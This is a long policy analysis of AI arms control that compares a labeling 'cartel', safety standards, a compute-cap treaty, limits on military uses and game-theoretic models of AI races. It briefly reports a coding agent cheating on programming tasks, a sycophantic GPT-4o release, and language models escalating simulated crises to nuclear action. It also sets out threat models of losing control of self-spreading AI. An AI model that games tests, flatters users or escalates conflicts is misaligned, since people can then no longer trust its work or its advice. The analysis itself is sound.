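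Their analysis covers peacetime. They expect the United States and China to keep modernising their forces and preparing for possible clashes, but they do not assume that war is inevitable. This is reasonable for a proposal about how states build up arms, but it leaves out war, when the rules would be hardest to keep. Their own example of rapid conversion comes from the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, and a state that is running out of weapons will use whatever it can convert.

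The argument depends less on when AGI arrives than on how far AI has already spread through the armed forces and the economy. Writing in 2025, Vaynman and Volpe thought AGI could emerge within five to ten years, and they expected its approach to strengthen the case for acting early. They believe time is already running out, because each new use of AI in either area makes military and commercial AI harder to separate. Systems such as Maven combined the two before the cartel had any rules, so its members would have to begin by taking apart some of their own systems.

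## The case for wider limits on AI

The cartel Vaynman and Volpe propose would not restrict civilian AI, and it would let members build any AI weapon as long as they labeled it. Advocates of wider limits worry about dangers that labels would not remove. Some want to limit frontier AI whatever its purpose, because they fear that the models themselves are dangerous. Others want to ban or regulate particular military uses, especially autonomous weapons and AI in the command of nuclear forces.

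### Danger in the models themselves

Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made an early and prominent call for AI arms control in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They asked whether AI would let small groups make viruses that could kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. According to Fujimoto and Benz, they wanted compulsory safeguards such as stress tests of new models, early talks with China, and a congressional commission of AI, military and policy experts.

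Kissinger had earlier been more pessimistic. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) quoted him as saying that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". His later proposal also met a political objection that would apply equally to the cartel. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) pointed out that Washington would be asking Beijing to help control AI while using export controls to keep advanced chips out of China.

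Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. External testing before a release typically took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, developers should also have been catching more faults before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

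These faults were far from catastrophic, so they are better evidence of haste than of coming disaster. For the disaster, Brundage relies on a forecast that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He describes four crises that haste could then cause:

- a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene;
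- a pre-emptive attack by a state that fears what a rival's AI will soon be able to do;
- a catastrophic biological or cyber attack carried out with the help of AI;
- the loss of human control over an advanced system.

Any of these could happen, he argues, whether the AI came from a company or a government.

Brundage wants common standards in three areas. People should keep oversight of AI; the most capable projects, perhaps five to ten, should meet a minimum level of security against theft; and developers should prevent their models from spreading the knowledge needed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As one test, he suggests that extracting a dangerous capability from a model should cost more than creating it by other means. States and companies that complied could get better access to chips and AI advances, while violators could lose that access, face sanctions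 or, in extreme cases, face military action.

Brundage's proposal resembles the cartel in that it would let competition continue under shared rules, and the volume's editors think a cartel could plausibly enforce his standards. But his rules would cover the most capable commercial models as well as weapons.

### What a compute threshold would require

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction, would go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used to train a model. The cap would apply to hospitals as well as armies.

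The draft measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and not restrict smaller ones. The cap is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Countries could still use existing models.

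Governments would have to find the AI chips already on their territory and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Members would also impose export controls and sanctions on countries that stayed outside, and could disrupt a project to build superintelligence if those measures failed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar "Compute Pause Button", which could restrict access to chips or use controls built into the hardware.

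The most unusual requirement is a ban on some research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed cap becomes less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP today, the requirement would fall to the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two years at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest.

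Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for safe specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. The restrictions might last decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing some benefits of AI, giving up the American lead, burdening industry and risking the exposure of sensitive information. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, although they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of such abuse. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

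### Keeping the option open

Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, asks whether governments that see no need for restraint today could still impose it if they changed their minds. He identifies 15 developments that could make this harder and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Those five are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, the release of models that can survive and spread without human help, more efficient algorithms, and entirely new ways of building AI.

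The danger is hard to undo because a trained model is easy to copy and takes far less hardware to run than to train. Training may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model, and the leading open models take up only about one terabyte. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to a rival government. A state that refuses inspections and later changes its mind cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

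For now, Barnett recommends more modest measures. Governments should track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with rivals about data centres and progress in AI. Dodge and Hochberg want some of the same things, but they would control chips to keep America ahead. This overlap could complicate negotiations, since Beijing may find it hard to tell whether a measure is meant to make mutual restraint possible or to hold China back.

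Barnett urges governments to act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. But for the same reason he cannot say how much time is left, and a sceptical government could dismiss his warning as one that would apply in any year. This objection matters less for his cheaper measures, which would also be useful for other kinds of AI regulation, but a halt lasting decades needs much stronger grounds. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the risk of extinction at around ten per cent, but these figures are personal judgements and the experts disagree widely.

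### Rules on particular military uses

A compute cap would not stop an army from putting an existing model into a weapon, which is a serious gap for people mainly worried about warfare. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement, agree on definitions of different levels of autonomy, and make states more open about the systems they plan and deploy.

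Lamberth and Scharre distinguish between arms control measures that deny access to a technology, those that ban or limit a weapon, and those that regulate how armed forces use it.

| What the rule limits | Earlier example | Possible rule for AI | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | A cap on computation used in training | Military use of models below the cap |
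| Capability | Ban on anti-personnel mines | A ban on small armed drones | The same software in other machines |
| Use | Limits on bombing cities | Human approval for nuclear launch | AI in the rest of the armed forces |

A rule on technology applies however the technology is used, so it blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Rules on capability and use leave civilian research alone, but they have to define what they forbid, and definitions can fail as technology changes. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when projectiles released it, so Germany's first large chlorine attack was technically permissible because its troops released the gas from canisters. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by forbidding lasers specifically designed to blind people, whatever their power. A similar rule for AI could still apply to models built after states signed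 it.

Rules based on purpose are harder to check when the purpose depends on software, because a state can change the software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest that states worried about drone swarms could ban all small armed drones, including those without AI. Armed forces would lose some weapons that nobody had worried about, but outsiders would not need to examine a small drone's code to see whether it carried a weapon.

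Another weakness of rules on use is that armed forces can break them by accident. Early restraint over bombing cities in the Second World War collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in reply. An autonomous weapon could cause a similar accident without anyone ordering an attack. Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. That counts against a rule allowing autonomous weapons only with human approval, especially if Ferguson is right that people would be too slow to stop a large drone swarm.

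Nuclear command is a narrower case. The Pentagon's plan to link its forces through shared data uses AI to analyse information for commanders, and it includes nuclear command and communications. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, and most of them sometimes chose violent or even nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. These simulations cannot show how an army would use AI advice, but they give governments a reason to keep launch decisions with people.

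Lamberth and Scharre warn that a rival probably could not observe whether a state was following such a rule. States may follow it anyway, because a government has little to gain from losing control of its own nuclear weapons. Brundage adds that neither Washington nor Beijing wants the other to lose control of its AI.

### Objections to the cartel

Brundage's argument implies that the cartel would not cover the most dangerous civilian models. Marks on missiles and warships would not stop terrorists from using a commercial model to design a pathogen, or a company from losing control of its own system. The cartel might do more about the other two crises he describes. Auditors could find faults that might start a flash war, and clearer information about a rival's weapons could make a pre-emptive attack less tempting. But a state might also attack because it feared a rival's commercial research,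 which the cartel would not cover.

People who want to ban particular military uses could object that the cartel would make those uses legitimate. Lamberth and Scharre do not discuss the cartel, but they warn that talks about military AI must not become "ethics-washing" that legitimises improper uses. They also think a simple ban helps to stigmatise a weapon. A label could do the opposite by making an autonomous weapon an approved product. Lamberth and Scharre argue that weapons may be easier to ban before armed forces come to depend on them. This challenges Vaynman and Volpe's claim that letting states build AI weapons openly would keep later limits possible, because armed forces might be unwilling to give the weapons up by the time governments wanted a ban.

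Vaynman and Volpe can reply that nobody could verify the wider limits without exposing too many secrets. A compute cap avoids part of this problem because it applies equally to civilian and military training, so inspectors would not have to tell the two apart. But they would still need access to data centres that might hold military and commercial secrets.

Barnett accepts that states may refuse to open military data centres and classified research programmes. He points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This precedent only partly answers the objection because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, nuclear inspections exposed little beyond the nuclear sites themselves. Barnett also expects leaders to tolerate more exposure if they come to believe that the alternative is catastrophe. The two sides therefore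 disagree about both what inspectors can check and how much fear could change what governments will accept.

The cartel's audits would also put secrets at risk, because they would cover some of the sites that states most want to hide. Vaynman and Volpe cannot reject wider limits simply for requiring intrusive inspections unless they can show that the cartel's audits would reveal much less.

Supporters of rules on military use argue instead that some limits work without inspectors. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections. Lamberth and Scharre think fear of retaliation in kind is the main reason states keep agreements, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves recommended rules on behaviour in 2023. Fear of retaliation works best when rivals can see a violation, as they could if an autonomous warship behaved aggressively near other ships. It offers much less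 protection against AI hidden inside a nuclear command system.

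## Do the incentives make an unconstrained race unavoidable?

Dasdan's proof rests on the premise that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how changing that premise affects his conclusion and which facts about AI matter most.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two states each decide, once, whether to hold back on some military use of AI or to race. The table gives one state's payoffs in two games, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

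| Game and choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a state gains most from racing when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

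The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Only the payoff for racing alone changes, to 2. A state that expects restraint now prefers to restrain, and a state that expects a race prefers to race, so either mutual restraint or a race can last. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff for a state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to restrain.

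The two games differ in how much a state gains by racing alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the dilemma with nuclear weapons that cost 1 unit to build and let whoever builds them first take 2 from the other side. A lone builder gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. The example includes no risk of ruining both sides at once. An AI race might carry that risk, and if it is large enough, racing alone becomes worse for a state than joint restraint.

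*The Manhattan Trap* argues on these grounds that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. It starts from the assumption, which often motivates racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the race would increase the danger of starting a great-power war, losing control of the technology and undermining liberal democracy.

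Two rivals can face a prisoner's dilemma on one issue and a stag hunt on another at the same time. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models handle such situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. One of its prisoner's dilemmas concerns a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones. A government might want to keep people in charge of nuclear launches as long as its rival did the same, but still be tempted to cheat on a drone limit.

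Some governments may be in neither game because they prefer a race by both sides to restraint by both. Such a government faces no dilemma, and better verification will not persuade it to hold back. Trump's remarks suggest this preference, as does Dodge and Hochberg's case for American speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing runs into severe difficulties even if only national self-interest counts.

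It is hard to tell from public statements which game someone thinks they are playing, because people in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome restraint by everyone. But only people in a stag hunt would hold back if they knew their rivals had. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. His reply, "I think so," is consistent with a stag hunt, although he risked nothing by saying it.

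### When the rivals meet again

A real race lasts years, so states can punish cheating. The following example shows how, using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates about AI.

Each period's payoff counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before (the discount factor). Both states restrain until one discovers the other cheating, after which both race for ever. A cheat earns 5 a period until its rival finds out after *L* periods, and 1 a period from then on. Expressed as a steady payoff per period, cheating is worth

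5(1 − 0.9^*L*) + 1(0.9^*L*) = 5 − 4(0.9^*L*),

while restraint is worth 3. If discovery takes six periods, cheating is worth about 2.87 and does not pay. If it takes seven, cheating is worth about 3.09 and does. Restraint therefore holds if the rival discovers cheating within six periods. If the cheat earns 10 instead of 5, restraint holds only if discovery comes within two.

More generally, let *T* be the payoff from cheating, *R* the payoff from joint restraint and *P* the payoff from a joint race. Restraint holds when the discount factor raised to the power *L*, the delay, is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The table shows how much the longest delay at which restraint still holds changes with the assumptions.

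| Case | Cheating | Joint restraint | Joint race | Longest delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 periods |
| Larger gain from cheating | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 periods |
| Restraint costs more, for example in exposed secrets | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 periods |
| Narrow limit with little at stake | 3.5 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 periods |
| Starting case, with a 20 per cent chance each period that the race ends | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 periods |

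Dasdan says repeated play can sustain cooperation only if the players are patient, the game repeats for ever and everyone can observe actions perfectly, and he thinks AI does not meet these conditions. But perfect observation is not necessary. In the starting case, a state that cheated in secret for six periods would still be worse off than if it had kept its word.

His point about repetition is stronger. The game need not last forever, but the players must expect it to continue long enough for punishment to matter. In the table's last row, the race may end in any period, and what follows does not depend on who cheated. This lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.72. If both sides knew exactly when the race would end, cooperation would unravel. Nobody could punish cheating in the last period, so both would cheat then. That would remove the reason to cooperate in the period before,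 and so on back to the start. A government that expects the race to end with AGI is therefore harder to hold to an agreement than one that expects the competition to continue.

The narrow limit is the case closest to selective arms control. A state would gain little by leaving the required marking off one class of drone, but it would also lose little if the rule collapsed, so the threat of collapse would not deter it much. Narrow limits are easiest to keep when cheating also puts something more valuable at risk, such as cooperation on other weapons.

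All these cases assume that a side that cheats loses its advantage once its rival finds out. If cheating instead produced a lasting lead, worth 3 or more a period even after discovery, a side would do better by cheating no matter how quickly its rival noticed.

### The conditions behind the cartel

Vaynman and Volpe accept most of this reasoning. In a footnote to their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they write that any agreement on AI must meet at least two conditions. A leader must be unable to keep an advantage secret for long, and the advantage it gains by cheating must be limited. In the example, these are the delay *L* and the payoff *T*. Vaynman and Volpe treat the conditions as separate, but how strict each must be depends on the other. States can tolerate a long-kept secret if it brings little advantage, but they may not tolerate a very large advantage even for a few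 months.

The cartel needs three further assumptions:

- Reaching AGI first must not give a state such a large advantage that it could eliminate its adversaries.
- A state must not gain a significant or long-lasting security advantage by making recognisable weapons hard to recognise.
- The cartel's rules must not expose company secrets that would weaken a member's wider position.

The assumption about AGI rules out a lasting lead, which would make any punishment ineffective. The assumption about company secrets keeps the value of restraint from falling. In the table, lowering that value from 3 to 2 cut the permitted delay from six periods to two.

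The assumption about recognisable weapons is the most specific to Vaynman and Volpe's proposal, and it is doubtful in some cases. A navy that could hide missile launchers among ordinary cargo ships might gain a lot, at least until its rival learned to search for them. In their footnote, Vaynman and Volpe identify what to measure but give no figures for how short a secret lead or how small an advantage must be, so they do not show that AI meets their conditions.

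### What models of the race find

The formal study of AI races began with "Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. The developer with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race, but if there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

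Suppose one developer has a capability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If both choose full safety, the stronger one wins. The weaker can overtake it by cutting safety to just under 0.9, which raises the risk of disaster to a little over ten per cent. The stronger developer can regain the lead with a small cut, and the weaker can then cut further. Cutting safety is most tempting when the competitors are close, because a small cut can then change who wins.

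According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowing a lot about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. But the developers in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so the model does not test whether the threat of a response could keep them careful.

Later models differ mostly in how they treat catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Extra safety slows a state down, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so a state in this model can only lose by being careful. The model shows what happens if governments care only about their relative position, but it doesn't establish that they do.

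*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes catastrophe into account and still concludes that racing is the only rational strategy. It argues that a catastrophe would harm every state equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares leading with following. On this view, even the prospect of extinction would not deter any state from racing.

Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for some situations. In their model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they think it would be much less bad. In between are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and cases where the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. Racing becomes more likely when the two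 are nearly level, when the winner takes more of the gains and when both are sure that superintelligence is achievable.

Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, they think there is currently little room for a moratorium.

A calculation with their 15 per cent figure shows why the two papers disagree. Suppose two states are equally capable, and a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. That is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 2.3, so a state that fears catastrophe this much will pause if its rival does.

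If the rival is already racing, however, the 15 per cent risk exists whatever the state does. The expected harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of the state's decision, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds, and joining the race at least offers a chance of winning. This makes the situation a stag hunt. If each racer instead adds a separate 15 per cent risk, dropping out makes everyone safer, and a state would do so even against a racing rival once *C* was above about 2.8. A government's choice therefore depends on how far its own restraint would reduce the danger, as well as on how bad a catastrophe would be.

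Two RAND studies also allow for more than one outcome. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) takes account of what states earn from AI on the way to AGI and what they believe about AGI's costs and arrival date. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

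### Why the speed of discovery matters

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh developed the models that deal most directly with secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means keeping AI development in step with safety research.

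The result depends on how fast safety advances (*g*, as a share of top speed), how much a firm gains from its own progress (α) and how much it loses from its rival's (β). If the risk from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and always racing is not. Between these limits, either can last. The limits are 0.5 and 1 when α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5.

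In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give the case of a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it still makes racing the better choice for the leader.

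They then suppose that each firm can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. If the risk is in the middle range and never rises above its upper limit, the firms can sustain pacing only if the hidden period is short enough. The maximum period depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. Their formula, applied to a constant risk with the values above and a discount rate of 3, gives a maximum about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Above the upper limit, the firms can sustain pacing however long models stay hidden, although they could still both race.

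Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator monitor their unreleased models. This seems to conflict with the finding in "Racing to the Precipice" that knowing more about rivals makes disaster more likely, but the effect of the information depends on whether firms can keep adjusting their behavior. A firm that chooses only once can use the information only to judge how many corners to cut. Firms that can keep adjusting can use it to punish cheating, and each has a reason to hold back if it expects to be punished.

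*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm notices immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the gains from going further, both will stop by a definite point. If they notice too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But noticing sooner can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and if the firms have too little trust that their rival is rational, they keep racing anyway.

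These models describe two profit-seeking firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Neither model includes war, but a state that falls behind may fear conquest, which is worse than losing market share. The models show that competition alone does not make restraint impossible, but not that restraint is likely, because racing remains a stable outcome under many of the same conditions.

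### How long leads last and who can see them

In the September remarks that CBS News reported, Trump did not say how he measured the American lead of one to two years. Späth observes that open-source models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. This is compatible with Trump's claim, because the open-source gap measures how quickly developers can match released models and excludes any that a company or government has kept to itself.

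A known lead also differs from a secret one. If China knows it is a year behind, it can negotiate, spend more or strengthen its defences. Vaynman and Volpe's condition concerns the time before the rival learns of the lead. A developer that used a new model internally for six months before announcing it would have a six-month secret lead, even if competitors matched the model a week after its release. The more often developers withhold their best models or give them only to selected customers, the harder it is to judge secret leads from publicly available models.

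Vaynman and Volpe count on commercial publicity to expose most breakthroughs, and Barnett gives another reason to doubt that a large programme could stay secret for long. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, and others might notice if a government recruited many of them. But a rival could not tell from their absence what they had built.

The military value of a lead also depends on what it is used for. An advance in drone guidance has little military value until factories have built the drones, which gives rivals time to see them and respond. An advance in finding software vulnerabilities could be useful within days. Keeping an advance secret for six months might therefore be tolerable under an agreement on drones but disastrous under one on cyberattacks. Nuclear forces may limit the value of any lead, since a state that can still retaliate is hard to eliminate.

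The most useful evidence on this question would be a dated record of past AI advances. For each advance, it would show when the capability first appeared inside a developer, when the rival government learned of it, when the rival matched it, and whether the developer's government could have done anything before then that the rival could not counter. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could date the capability's first appearance, and intelligence agencies would know more about when the rival learned of it. If secret leads usually lasted a few months and gave only modest military advantages, Dasdan's central premise would fail for most military uses of AI. A single secret lead that would have let one state disarm the other would strongly support his argument and, under the condition in Vaynman and Volpe's own footnote, would also rule out the cartel.

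## Can military and civilian AI be told apart?

The sooner a rival discovers cheating on a limit, the less the cheater gains, and a rival can discover it only by recognising a military system as military. The evidence suggests that whether this is possible with AI depends on the use, though Dasdan thinks it is impossible because companies and armies use the same models. Observers can usually recognise AI inside a weapon because they can recognise the weapon. But a general model that helps officers plan or read intelligence may be identical to one that a bank uses, and examining the model would not reveal who was using it.

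### What makes a technology recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes in *Dual Use Deception*:

- Physical properties, such as size, shape and materials. Warships look different from merchant ships, but some lethal agents that also have peaceful uses are microscopic.
- The development path, meaning the equipment and methods that developers need. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.
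- The deployment pattern, meaning where and how states use the technology. An underground silo on a remote range looks nothing like a space centre.
- The speed of conversion from civilian to military use. A slow conversion gives other states time to notice.

When these attributes support different conclusions, Vaynman and Volpe decide which matters most. A state can also disguise a weapon, but the disguise makes it less effective, as happened when navies made metal warships look like merchant vessels.

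A particular concern with AI is how quickly civilian systems can be converted to military use. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Turning any of these molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, and the article notes that existing controls on chemical warfare agents would limit or prevent some of it.

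Integration determines how much else an inspection could expose. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, the range of tasks a technology performs, and marginal cost, the cost of developing and deploying each additional unit. Cheap technologies spread further, as small drones did after commercial competition lowered their price. AI software should spread further still, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

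### The study of 24 technologies

To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or a weapons platform, such as a ship or an aircraft. They checked the list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and used histories of failed talks to find limits that states had discussed but never agreed. This gave 24 technologies. Five changed enough over time to count twice, so the study covers 29 episodes. For example, the study counts drones as easy to recognise until 2006 and hard to recognise afterwards.

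Using a written codebook, they graded distinguishability in each episode as high or low, and graded integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. They then searched treaties and negotiating records for signs that the difficulty of detecting violations, or the fear of disclosing secrets, had limited what states could agree to. The grades produce four zones. The table shows how many of the outcomes they list were agreements.

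| Zone | Easy to tell apart? | Use | Episodes | With an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Detection constraint | No | Mostly narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Mostly wide | 16 | 16 | Naval vessels |
| Dead zone | No | Mostly wide | 5 | 1 | Space technology after 1970 |

Nuclear technology is hard to recognise as military until late in a weapons programme. A 1963 American intelligence estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". States still accepted inspectors under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, because inspectors could learn little from the plants beyond whether they were being used for weapons.

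Naval vessels have the opposite combination. The Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its large guns, heavy armour and unusual building methods.

Both problems occur together in the dead zone. In 1978, President Carter's administration set out to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but a 1984 report to Congress warned that they could reveal too much about American space systems. Three rounds of talks had failed by 1989.

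### How far to trust the study

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it, five are neutral and none count against it.

The study is good evidence that recognisable weapons are easier to limit, but weaker evidence for a dead zone in which wide use makes an unrecognisable technology nearly impossible to control. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to recognise, although in three of them victors imposed limits on defeated powers. They did so in only four of the 11 episodes where it was hard to recognise. Within those 11, they reached agreement in three of the six episodes involving narrowly used technologies and one of the five involving widely used ones, a gap that one different outcome in each group could reverse.

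Some of the coding is also open to challenge. Vaynman and Volpe grade both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as hard to recognise, with narrow military use and wide civilian use, yet they put only biological weapons in the dead zone. Moving chemical weapons there would give the zone a clear success, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although their table records that states considered limiting drones and cyber weapons but not motor vehicles. States may have seen no reason to limit them.

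The theory is also hard to refute where it predicts "modest" prospects. Vaynman and Volpe count both the failure to limit rockets in the 1960s and the success of nuclear inspections as strong support for the same hypothesis. In defence, they can cite the negotiating records, which show officials worrying about the problems the theory describes. But they made the judgements themselves, and they hold other causes equal, so the study cannot show how much recognisability matters compared with trust or the balance of power.

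AI is not one of the 24 technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's study. The study excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and their later chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues treats AI as one of these. They left these technologies out partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. Most would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreements, so including them would have made the results look stronger. Their forecast for AI is therefore an extrapolation from weapons to a technology that improves weapons.

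### How rockets separated and satellites merged

The separation of Soviet missiles from space rockets is the best evidence that a technology can leave the difficult zones. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main sites of the Soviet space programme. But when the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, American intelligence had no way to tell what the rockets were for.

By the early 1970s, missiles had moved into silos and space launchers had grown larger to lift heavier payloads. The American estimate of 1971 attributed the change largely to Soviet ambitions in space, since more complicated missions required separate boosters and launch facilities.

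Other historians credit better spy satellites, the approach of nuclear parity, or fear after the Cuban missile crisis. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity and fear made agreement more attractive, but argue that neither explains why telling the rockets apart was no longer a problem. They probably give satellites too little credit. A silo reassures a rival only if the rival can see it, so the new designs and better satellites probably worked together.

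Their comparison with anti-satellite weapons is more persuasive. Washington and Moscow signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling over what counted as a weapon. The period of better relations lasted until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. General hostility therefore cannot explain why the two governments agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, although what each side stood to gain may also have differed.

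Military and civilian spacecraft were also once easy to tell apart. In the 1960s American officials were confident that they could spot a Soviet nuclear weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. The distinction became less clear in the 1970s because satellites and crewed spacecraft became more capable, though no government intended this. The remaining differences between military and civilian AI could disappear in the same way.

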